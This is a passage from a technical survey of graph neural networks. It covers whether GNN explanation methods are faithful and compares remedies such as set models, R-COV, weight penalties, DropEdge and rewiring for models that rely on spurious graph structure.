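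An explanation is faithful if it highlights the parts of the graph that the model used, and true of the label if it highlights the parts that determine the label. If a network relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation highlights that shortcut, which makes it false of the label but useful to someone looking for shortcuts. An explanation that looks plausible to a chemist or a doctor may be neither faithful nor true of the label. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, calls judging whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible an unsolved problem, because outside synthetic data there is rarely a known correct explanation for comparison.

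### Edge scores for a label that needs no edges

Consider again the one-layer linear GNN that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues analysed. After training on 5-regular graphs with a graph-less label, it has w₂ = 5w₁ and makes no errors on regular graphs. An edge between nodes i and j adds xⱼ to the neighbour sum of i, and xᵢ to that of j. Deleting the edge therefore lowers the output by

5w₁·(xᵢ + xⱼ)

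On a 5-regular graph, these scores add up to 25/26 of the output. A more elaborate method, the Shapley value, averages the effect of adding an edge over every order in which the edges could be added. It gives the same scores here, because each edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges are present. The scores measure exactly how much each edge contributes to the network's output, even though the label does not depend on any of these edges.

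Deleting a single edge can change the predicted class. Suppose the values w₁·xᵢ add up to 0.2 over the whole graph, so the output is 26 × 0.2 = 5.2, and two linked nodes have the values 1 and 0.5. Deleting the edge between them lowers the output by 7.5, to −2.3, which makes the prediction wrong. Deleting all the edges leaves an output of 0.2, so the prediction is right again.

The mistake of reading such scores as facts about the label is easier to spot with molar mass. The linear GNN from the earlier example predicts the mass of every compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen that has only single bonds. For ethanol, deletion gives the carbon-oxygen bond a score of 9.2, the oxygen-hydrogen bond 6.9, the carbon-carbon bond 5.6, and each of the five carbon-hydrogen bonds 3.3. The eight scores add up to 38.4, while ethanol's molar mass is 46. Read as facts about mass, they would mean that most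 of ethanol's mass is in its bonds, but molar mass is the sum of the masses of the atoms.

### When the planted answer is not the model's answer

Researchers often test explanation methods on synthetic graphs whose labels depend on a planted subgraph, commonly a "house" (a square with a triangle on top). A method scores well if it highlights the planted subgraph's edges. Faber and colleagues argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that this comparison can mislead, because the trained network may not have used the planted subgraph. A method that correctly identifies what the network did use then scores badly.

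*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house predicted the label in nearly all cases, but so did its square alone and its triangle alone. A network that recognised only the triangle would therefore be about as accurate as one that recognised the whole house. A faithful explanation of that network would highlight three of the house's six edges and be scored as half right, while a method that always highlighted the whole house would get a perfect score.

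One way around this is to compare the explanation with the model's own behaviour. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself does. One such score, which *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses, compares the class probabilities P for the full input with the probabilities Q for the explanation alone:

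unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the network gives the two classes 90% and 10% on the full graph, and 60% and 40% on the explanation, the score is about 0.20.

These measures do not settle the question either. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation, so a measure of faithfulness means little without a measure of size. But a very small explanation can also score poorly. Suppose a molecule contains two copies of the group that makes the network predict "active". One copy is sufficient for the prediction, but deleting it does not change the prediction, because the other copy remains. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks, minimal explanations of this kind have zero faithfulness when the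 measure includes both sufficiency and necessity. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) that an explanation can be highly faithful by one published measure and unfaithful by another.

### Networks that explain themselves

GSAT and DIR, from the previous section, are self-explaining GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the label from it. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) reported that the faithfulness of such explanations varied greatly between datasets. This made it hard to assert that they are faithful by construction, even though the classifier receives only the selected subgraph.

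The weakness is that the extractor sees the whole graph. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a label that does not depend on graph structure. Each graph has randomly connected red and blue nodes, and the label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no edges and carry no information about the class.

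A network can still classify every graph correctly with explanations that contain only the green or the violet node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if blue nodes are the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier then needs only the colour of the selected node, which encodes the answer the extractor has already computed. Azzolin and colleagues prove that when every graph contains a suitable uninformative node for each class, solutions of this kind reach the lowest possible expected loss in five self-explaining designs, including GSAT, so minimising the loss does not rule them out.

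Common faithfulness measures can miss the problem. For example, a graph may have six red nodes, four blue nodes and a green node, which the network selects. Deleting edges doesn't change the prediction, because the extractor only counts nodes. Deleting everything except the green node doesn't change it either, because that leaves no blue majority. But deleting three red nodes puts blue in the majority and flips the prediction, even though the green node remains.

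The researchers' measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), tests for such cases. It keeps the explanation, restores different parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. In the experiments, the researchers tried 50 partial graphs for each explanation and rejected the explanation if any of them changed the predicted class. On networks whose explanations were known to be unfaithful, EST rejected at least about half of the explanations in cases where some existing measures rejected almost none.

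Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks without such manipulation. The table compares EST with Fid−, a standard measure that deletes everything outside the explanation. SMGNN is a design that penalises large explanations.

| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% |
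| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% |

In the digit graphs, each node is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and edges join adjacent patches. GSAT highlighted the digit, but SMGNN highlighted patches of background. On sentences, SMGNN highlighted emotional words, which suits a sentiment task, while DIR highlighted punctuation and filler words. GSAT's perfect score on sentences is uninformative because it returned the whole sentence as its explanation, leaving EST nothing to restore.

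These figures show that unfaithful explanations can arise unintentionally, but not how common they are in ordinary use. The researchers had tuned the networks to give small explanations. On sentences, they limited DIR to 10% of the nodes, compared with 60% in its original setting. EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because some of the partial graphs may be unlike anything in the training data.

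Relaxing the limit on explanation size can also make explanations inconsistent. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that weak limits let in unnecessary edges, so networks trained with different random seeds highlighted different parts of the graph.

Feeding a network its own explanation as input can also produce a different explanation. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this to message passing. The network computes an edge's score from the vectors of its two nodes, and those vectors depend on the surrounding edges, so weakening some edges changes the scores of others. On synthetic graphs with planted motifs, the motif's edges mostly kept their scores, and the changes were mainly in other edges. They therefore reduce each edge's score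 in proportion to how much it changes on the second pass. With the correction at a strength of 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up at 0.45, below an edge that stays at 0.8. The correction adds about 4–6% to the computing time.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, train networks to reproduce their own explanations because they consider this closely tied to faithfulness. But an explanation can be self-consistent without being faithful. If the extractor in the red-and-blue example receives only the green node, it finds no blue majority and selects the green node again. The explanation is consistent even though it has nothing to do with how the network reached its answer.

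### Ligand edges and interaction edges

A GNN that predicts how strongly a ligand binds to a protein may rely on what it has memorised about the ligand or the protein, as DeepPurpose does, instead of on how the two fit together. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) used explanations to investigate this in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*.

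They trained six GNNs on the same data. The input graphs represent protein–ligand complexes and have edges within the protein, within the ligand, and between the two (interaction edges). For each test prediction, they ranked the edges with two methods and counted how many of the top 25 were of each kind. The first number in each cell comes from EdgeSHAPer, which estimates Shapley values for edges, and the second from GNNExplainer. The error is the root mean squared error, averaged over complexes with low, medium and high affinity.

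| Network | Ligand edges | Interaction edges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.9% / 50.9% | 23.2% / 41.4% | 1.28 |
| GAT | 65.6% / 63.5% | 22.9% / 28.5% | 1.23 |
| GIN | 59.5% / 69.1% | 24.5% / 23.9% | 1.37 |
| GINE | 62.3% / 70.6% | 28.0% / 25.0% | 1.40 |
| GraphSAGE | 69.2% / 62.2% | 20.7% / 30.0% | 1.23 |
| GC-GNN | 44.8% / 42.8% | 43.6% / 50.7% | 1.35 |

Protein edges made up no more than 16% of the top 25 edges on average for any network. Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that memorising ligands, but not proteins, strongly influences what these networks learn. They add that some architectures give more weight to interactions when predicting high affinities. The evidence is strongest for GC-GNN, where the share of interaction edges rose from 34% at low affinity to 52% at high affinity with EdgeSHAPer, and from 41% to 58% with GNNExplainer.

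For other networks, the result depends on the method. With EdgeSHAPer, the GCN's interaction share is 20% for low affinities and 22% for high ones, while with GNNExplainer it is 25% and 53%. For GIN, one method shows a rise from 17% to 30% and the other a slight fall. Both methods explain the same predictions from the same networks, so either at least one of the two rankings is a poor guide to what the network used, or they measure different things.

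Inferring memorisation from the high ranking of ligand edges also needs more evidence. The same edges would rank highly if a network had learned a general rule, such as that larger ligands tend to bind more strongly. The shares also mean little without the mix of edges in the whole graph, since ligand edges would fill much of the top 25 by chance if they were common enough. The prediction errors give some independent support for the suspicion that the networks had learned little about binding. All six networks had errors of 0.5 to 0.9 at medium affinity but about 1.5 to 1.7 at low or high affinity, as one would expect if their predictions stayed close to the average.

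Evaluating the networks on unfamiliar ligands, or shuffling structures among ligands as the AI-Bind researchers did, would test for memorisation more directly. Either experiment would also show whether using interactions helps. GC-GNN used them most, but three of the other networks had smaller errors on this test set.

### Asking people to correct the explanation

When an explanation exposes a shortcut, an expert can point it out. Younesian and colleagues turned this into a training method called XIGL in August 2026. It explains a prediction by its gradients, which measure how strongly the predicted class scores respond to a small change in each node's features. The procedure has four steps:

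1. Train a GNN on a few graphs for which an expert has marked each node as relevant or irrelevant.
2. Compute the gradients for the remaining training graphs and choose a batch to show the expert.
3. Add the expert's marks for this batch to the training data.
4. Continue training on all the marked graphs, and repeat from step 2 until the annotation budget runs out.

The marks enter the loss through a penalty. If sⱼ is the gradient for node j, the loss is

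classification loss + λ · (sum of sⱼ² over irrelevant nodes) / (sum of sⱼ² over all nodes)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If three nodes have gradients of 3, 1 and 1 and the expert marks the first as irrelevant, the fraction is 9/11, or 0.82. If further training lowers that node's gradient to 1, the fraction falls to 0.33. Without the denominator, the network could remove the penalty by shrinking all its gradients, including those for relevant nodes.

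Younesian and colleagues propose filling the batch with the graphs whose gradients are most concentrated on a few nodes. They reason that networks learn simple patterns first, so a shortcut should produce very definite explanations. They compared this method with choosing graphs whose gradients are evenly spread, graphs whose predicted class is most uncertain, and random graphs.

One test used superpixel graphs of handwritten digits. The colours of the top-left and bottom-right patches matched the digit in the training set but were random in the test set. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. In the last two columns, the network received marks for about 500 graphs.

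| Network | No marks | All graphs marked | Random choice | Concentrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.3% | 30.6% | 26.5% | 28.8% |
| GIN | 0.2% | 33.4% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 31.5% | 30.7% | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| GAT | 22.6% | 25.3% | 26.9% | 28.6% |

Marking every training graph raised GIN's accuracy by 33 points and changed the other networks' accuracy by less than 5. Without marks, GIN scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Following truly random colours would also give about 10%, so GIN probably followed test colours that almost never matched the digit. Even with every graph marked, no network exceeded 34%. GSAT reached 94.7% on digits without the coloured patches, so the marks recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

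In the earlier test with planted motifs and one purple or cyan node, marks on every training graph raised average accuracy from 51–60% to 71–74%. The standard deviations were around 20 points, which suggests that the model avoided relying on the shortcut in some runs but not others. The penalty may be too weak for this shortcut. A node's effect on the output is roughly its gradient times its feature value, but the penalty counts only the gradient. The shortcut colours had a value of 100, so a gradient of 0.01 there can change the output as much as a gradient of 1 at an ordinary node. It adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the penalty's sum of squares.

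The evidence for choosing the graphs carefully is also weak. Younesian and colleagues describe concentrated gradients as the most consistent strategy, but that strategy beat random choice in only four of eight comparisons across the two datasets, and most of the differences were smaller than the standard deviations.

Both tests involve coloured nodes, and the method may not carry over to reliance on edges, because the expert marks only nodes. In the Sum task, the label depends on the features of every node, so an expert would correctly mark all the nodes as relevant. The penalty would then be zero however heavily the network used the edges.

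### From a highlighted pattern to a test

An explanation can suggest which part of the structure a network relies on, and researchers can then test this with graphs built for the purpose. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates a typical graph for each class instead of explaining single predictions. For some classes in a synthetic dataset, the generated graph did not match the motif that defined the class, and the researchers suspected that the GNN had learned only part of the motif. They then built graphs that contained a misleading pattern but not the real motif. As they had predicted, the GNN assigned many of these graphs to the wrong class.

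The same approach works for a suspected shortcut in real data. If the explanations of a toxicity model keep highlighting a certain ring, the ring can be tested as the suspected pattern in the previous section's comparison of matched and mismatched graphs. Before running that comparison, it helps to check whether a second explanation method, and a network retrained from another random seed, also highlight the ring. If they don't, there is reason to look for other candidates, though even full agreement wouldn't prove that the model relies on the ring.

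An explanation that shows no suspicious edges is much weaker evidence, because a self-explaining network can highlight harmless nodes while its predictions depend on something else. The edge swaps and the shifted test set are still worth running even then.

Even a faithful explanation is not enough to decide whether to trust the model, because that also depends on which graphs the model will receive. The linear network makes errors on stars but not on regular graphs, and we cannot tell this from the formula for its edge scores alone, because the formula is the same for every graph.

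## Reducing reliance on the graph

The choice of remedy depends on what the earlier tests found.

| Finding | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| The label cannot depend on the edges | A set model |
| Accuracy is the same or better without the edges, but they may carry information | A set model, compared with a GNN on graphs with more even degrees |
| The edges help, but predictions fail on graphs of another shape | A penalty on the topological weights, or random changes to the edges during training |
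| The edges help for some nodes and hurt for others | A network that learns how much to use the neighbours |
| A particular pattern looks like a shortcut | Training data in which the pattern no longer matches the label |

### Leaving the edges out

A set model is the safest choice when the label does not depend on the graph, because its predictions cannot change with the edges. If the label does depend on the edges, a set model can perform much worse than a model that uses them. In *Aggregation Buffer*, Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully tuned GCN with a feed-forward network that used only the node features, on 12 node-classification datasets. The feed-forward network scored higher on CS, a co-authorship graph (93.6% vs. 91.9%), and on Actor (34.9% vs. 30.2%), but much lower on Cora (64.9% vs. 83.4%).

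*Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) tested GNNs on graphs that were meant to supply background knowledge. Deleting every edge left their performance largely unchanged on nearly all the datasets. In such cases, a set model loses almost no accuracy and removes the risk of failure on new graphs.

If it is unclear whether the label depends on the graph, the best approach is to train one model with the graph and one without it, then choose between them on validation data that include changed graphs. Ordinary validation data share the structure of the training data, so they favour a network that relies on a shortcut. The changed graphs need correct labels, and swapping edges at random keeps the labels correct only if they don't depend on the graph. Otherwise the changed graphs should be real ones, such as graphs from another laboratory, or the largest graphs in the collection if these are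 left out of the training set. The final test needs a separate set of changed graphs that was not used to choose the model.

### Evening out the degrees

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proposed a remedy called R-COV for graphs that may be informative. Since GNNs coped best with regular graphs in their experiments, they made each graph more regular without removing anything from it:

1. Calculate the average coefficient of variation (COV) of the degrees in the dataset.
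2. Add edges between low-degree nodes until the COV falls to 80% or 50% of its original value. Validation data decide between the two.
3. Give every original edge the feature 1 and every added edge the feature 0.5, and train a GNN that reads edge features.

A star with 20 nodes has a mean degree of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 3.92, so its COV is 2.06. Joining the 19 outer nodes in a ring doubles the number of edges and raises each outer node's degree from 1 to 3. The mean degree is then 3.8 and the COV is 0.92, or 44% of the original. A linear network trained on 5-regular graphs classifies about 66% of the stars without the ring correctly, by the calculation in the section on changing the graphs. Adding the ring raises this to about 77% if the network treats the new edges like the old ones.

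In tests with four architectures on 11 datasets, R-COV raised the average score in all 44 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. The table shows seven of the datasets. MolHIV scores are AUROC values times 100, and the others are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Set model | GraphConv, original | GraphConv, R-COV | Best of four GNNs, R-COV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 64.2 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
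| DD | 77.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| Proteins | 74.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| IMDB-M | 48.2 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| NCI1 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| MolHIV | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Reddit-B | 80.9 | 83.2 | 87.0 | 92.3 |

On Enzymes and DD, the set model still did slightly better than all four GNNs with R-COV. R-COV therefore does not replace the comparison with a set model.

The gains are consistent, but they may not come from more even degrees, because added edges also shorten the paths between nodes. In a GNN with few layers, distant nodes cannot affect each other, and in a deep one, information from very many nodes has to fit into a fixed-size vector, a problem known as over-squashing. On Proteins, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added edges, up to the complete graph. They note that this agrees with earlier work in which a complete graph in the last layer improved the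 flow of information. A complete graph has both the most even degrees and the shortest paths, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

A useful control would add the same number of edges at random, with the same edge features. If this control worked as well as R-COV, the choice of low-degree nodes would not matter. Random edges also lower the COV somewhat, because they raise the mean degree, so a stricter control would add the edges mainly at high-degree nodes. This would shorten paths but keep the degrees uneven.

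The edge features are a third possible cause. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues write that these features let the network ignore the added edges. But in the GraphConv formula in their appendix, the edge feature only adds a term to the neighbour sum. The network can use it to count the edges of each kind, but it cannot give an added neighbour's features less weight than an original neighbour's. The two attention architectures can weight the two kinds of neighbour differently.

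R-COV also allows the network to rely on the edges, as networks trained on regular graphs do. New graphs must be modified in the same way before prediction, and the extra edges increase computing time.

### Penalising the topological weights

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest that regularising the topological weights may help when the graph is known to contribute little. They did not test this, but the one-layer linear network from the section on gradient descent shows what to expect. The calculations here are not from their paper. Suppose the penalty on the topological weights is k times as strong as the penalty on the root weights. On r-regular graphs, training then solves

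minimise ‖w₁‖² + k‖w₂‖², subject to y(w₁ + rw₂)·s ≥ 1 for every training graph

At the minimum, w₁ = Σαys as before, but now kw₂ = rΣαys. Therefore

w₂ = (r/k)w₁

With r = 5 and k = 25, w₂ is a fifth of w₁ instead of five times as large. On a star with 20 nodes, the centre's features then get a weight of 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, and each outer node's features get a weight of 1.2. Without the extra penalty, these weights are 96 and 6. If the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the output with the extra penalty has the correct sign for about 84% of these stars.

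| Penalty factor k | w₂ as a multiple of w₁ | Predicted accuracy on 20-node stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 66% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 94% |

A learning rate k times smaller for the topological weights has the same effect if both sets of weights start at zero and training uses plain gradient descent.

Since all of these networks make perfect predictions on regular graphs, choosing k requires irregular validation graphs.

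The penalty makes predictions worse if the label depends on the edges. In the edge-counting example from the section on changing the graphs, every training graph had 10 nodes and 15 edges, and the smallest weights that fit them predicted 1,500 edges for a graph that had 1,650. With k = 25, the weights become about 1.10 and 0.13. These still fit the training graphs exactly, but the prediction falls to about 547.

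Without a penalty, averaging over neighbours instead of summing does not solve the problem. A node with many neighbours no longer receives a larger total, but its features still enter many other nodes' averages. In the star, each outer node has only the centre as a neighbour, so the centre's features are the whole of 19 averages, while each outer node contributes 1/19 of one average. With averaging, training on regular graphs gives w₂ = w₁, so the centre's total weight is 20 and each outer node's is about 1.05. Under the same assumptions about the features, the predicted accuracy is about 64%, slightly lower than with sums. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also ran the Sum task with normalised neighbour sums, and accuracy still varied with the type of graph.

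The GCN's weights, which depend on the degrees of both nodes, do better here. The same calculation gives about 81%, even though a GCN cannot leave out a node's neighbours.

### Dropping edges at random

DropEdge, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes random edges in each training pass and uses the full graph for prediction. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) describes several variants. DropNode stops selected nodes from sending anything to their neighbours, DropAgg stops them from receiving anything, and DropGNN does both. These methods are mainly meant to reduce over-smoothing, in which the vectors of all nodes become alike after many layers.

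In principle, DropEdge should also reduce reliance on edges. Suppose training removes each edge with probability p and divides the remaining neighbour sum by 1 − p to keep its average unchanged. In a one-layer linear network, the variance of node i's output is then

p/(1 − p) · Σ (w₂·xⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the neighbours j. Only the topological weights appear in it. Saber and Salehi-Abari (2026), in *RADE*, explain that random changes to the graph add approximately this kind of variance to the training loss, weighted more heavily where the prediction is uncertain. Dropping edges therefore works much like a separate penalty on the topological weights. It also turns regular training graphs into irregular ones, on which relying on the edges can cause errors.

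DropEdge's gains on standard benchmarks are close to zero. Lee and colleagues found that it had a higher average than the plain GCN on only two of their 12 datasets, and on Squirrel it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 38.4%. In the newer test by Saber and Salehi-Abari, DropEdge helped on eight of 14 datasets, hurt on five and tied on one, and every change was smaller than one point.

Lee and colleagues explain this by splitting the training loss into two parts. The first measures how far the predictions on the full graph are from the true labels, and the second how much the predictions change when edges are removed. DropEdge reduced the second part but increased the first. They blame the architecture, since a GCN's vectors can change with the edges even when the previous layer's vectors stay the same. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the change, so it doesn't prove that training must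 fail. It also covers only GCNs. In a network with separate topological weights, setting those weights to zero would make the second part of the loss zero.

These benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary test data, often on graphs where the edges help. They provide little evidence on whether DropEdge protects a network trained on a graph-less label when the graphs change. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues list this as an open question, and the Sum task would be a good way to test it.

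### Two ways to improve on DropEdge

Saber and Salehi-Abari trace part of the weakness to a mismatch between training and prediction. If training drops half the edges, a network that sums over neighbours gets sums half as large as it will at prediction time. Their method, RADE, corrects for this, adds random edges during training, and automatically adjusts the rates of dropping and adding. In one version, RADE-OF, the effects of the added edges cancel out on average, so the edges act only as noise. In the other, RADE-OFS, their average effect remains at prediction time and weakly connects every node to all the others.

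Both versions had a higher average than the plain GCN on all 14 datasets, but most gains were below one point, and many were smaller than the standard deviations. The researchers had switched off other regularisers, such as weight decay and dropout, to isolate the effect of changing the graph, so ordinary tuning may provide much of the same benefit. On Arxiv, RADE-OF raised the GCN from 70.5% to 71.1%, but the tuned GCN of Lee and colleagues reached 71.8% without changing any edges.

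The largest gains came on MUTAG, which is very small, and on a peptide dataset where distant parts of the molecule affect the label. Average precision on the peptides rose from 55.1% to 56.1% with RADE-OF and to 57.0% with RADE-OFS. This suggests that better connections explain some of the benefit of adding edges, which supports the rival explanation for R-COV. The evidence is not conclusive, because a weak connection to every other node also makes the degrees more even.

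Lee and colleagues instead add a block of parameters, the aggregation buffer, to a trained GNN. They freeze the original weights and train only the buffer, randomly dropping edges, to keep the predictions stable. The buffer transforms a node's own earlier vectors, divides the result by the node's degree plus one, and adds it to the neighbour aggregate, so it contributes most to nodes with few neighbours.

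The buffer raised the GCN's average accuracy on all 12 datasets. On CS, it brought the GCN level with the network that sees no edges. On Actor, it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 30.6%, which closed less than a tenth of the gap to the 34.9% reached by the network without edges. A model that ignores the edges can therefore still be the better choice after the buffer is added.

Part of the improvement may come from giving the GCN a separate path for a node's own features. On PubMed, the plain GCN reached 86.5% accuracy, the GCN with an ordinary residual connection instead of the buffer reached 87.5%, and the GCN with the buffer reached 87.6%. But GraphSAGE already has separate weights for the node itself, and the buffer still raised its accuracy on PubMed by a percentage point.

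### Training on randomised graphs

A more drastic form of augmentation keeps each graph's nodes and label but gives it new edges in every training pass. Take the path A–B–C with features 2, −3 and 2 and a positive label. The feature sum is 1 and the degree-weighted sum is −2, so the smallest weights with a margin of 1 are w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.4. Now add a copy of the same graph with A in the middle, which has a degree-weighted sum of 3. The weights must satisfy both

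w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1

Three times the first condition plus twice the second gives 5w₁ ≥ 5. The smallest weights are therefore w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the network does not use the edges after training on one set of features with two arrangements of edges. Real data have many more features and need more copies, but the copies require no extra labeling.

Randomising the edges works because the label stays correct when they change. If the label does depend on the edges, randomising them destroys information, as Coupette and colleagues showed on NCI1 and MolHIV. If the label certainly does not depend on the graph, a set model achieves the same goal more simply. Randomisation is more useful when only part of the structure matters. For example, if node degrees affect the label but the choice of neighbours does not, degree-preserving rewiring can randomise the neighbours while keeping the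 degrees fixed.

Choosing the changes deliberately may work better than making them at random. *Graph Augmentation for Cross Graph Domain Generalization* (2025) trains GNNs to work on graphs from a different source. Dropping low-weight edges consistently beat dropping random ones. The paper also adds edges between nodes that spectral clustering groups together. A network that used only these new edges was still competitive. Adding them without dropping low-weight edges gave poor results, so some of the original edges seem to have been harmful on new graphs.

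### Rewiring by feature similarity

Another option is to change the graph so that relying on it does less harm. Jamadandi and colleagues tried this to reduce memorisation. Their method ranks pairs of nodes by the cosine similarity of their features, then adds edges between similar nodes or deletes edges between dissimilar ones. They used feature similarity as a substitute for homophily because raising homophily directly would require the labels the network has to predict.

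The table shows the results of adding edges to the syn-cora graphs, averaged over three runs. The method added 1,000 edges in the first three rows and 500 in the last.

| Edge homophily before | Homophily after | Memorised, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.02 | 83.6%, 78.5% | 14.6%, 23.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 64.0%, 59.6% | 33.3%, 38.7% |
| 0.51 | 0.55 | 45.9%, 43.2% | 63.3%, 70.3% |
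| 0.69 | 0.70 | 26.0%, 25.2% | 77.3%, 79.1% |

Rewiring also made it harder for an attacker to tell which nodes had been in the training set. On the graph with no homophily, the attack's AUROC fell by more than 20% from 0.94.

The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the number of edges partly by looking at test accuracy. Higher homophily also seems unlikely to explain the gain in the first row, where homophily rose only from 0 to 0.02 while accuracy rose by 9 points. The new edges may have helped by letting the GCN average over nodes with similar features. A network without edges would be a useful comparison, because edges built from feature similarity add no information to the features.

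Deleting edges is riskier. On the graph with a homophily of about 0.5, it raised the memorisation rate by 2.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On a heterophilic graph, the deleted edges may be the informative ones. The rewiring experiments used only synthetic graphs. Even after rewiring, the GCN still relies on whatever graph it receives.

### Learning how much to use the neighbours

The remedies so far apply one policy to the whole dataset, but some nodes may benefit from their neighbours more than others. On CS, Lee and colleagues compared two groups of nodes: the third whose neighbours most often shared their label, and the third whose neighbours least often did.

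| Network | Most similar neighbours | Least similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| No edges | 97.0% | 86.0% |
| GCN | 99.3% | 76.8% |
| GCN with aggregation buffer | 98.6% | 82.8% |

The edges help the first group by 2 points and hurt the second by 9. A network that could distinguish the groups would do better than either a GCN or a set model. The buffer achieves part of this improvement, but makes results slightly worse for the first group.

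GATE, the attention network of Mustafa and Burkholz, is a reasonable choice when the graph may matter, because it can reduce the neighbours' influence where they don't help and still use them where they do. One variant has only one more parameter per feature in each layer than a GAT. The test in the first section does not show how well GATE finds this balance when the features are noisy.

A simpler design runs a feed-forward network on the node features alongside the GNN and combines the two. In *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, one GNN's performance dropped sharply when the researchers added random edges, and including a feed-forward network appeared to reduce the drop.

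A model that can ignore a node's neighbours will not necessarily learn to do so, as the linear GNN shows. A gate also learns from the training data, so if a structural shortcut lowers the training error, training favours letting it through. The invariant-subgraph methods and expert corrections from the previous two sections address shortcuts more directly, but their gains were small or inconsistent. Adding graphs that break the correlation to the training set is more dependable when such graphs can be collected.

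Whichever remedy someone chooses, the edge swaps are worth repeating on the new model.
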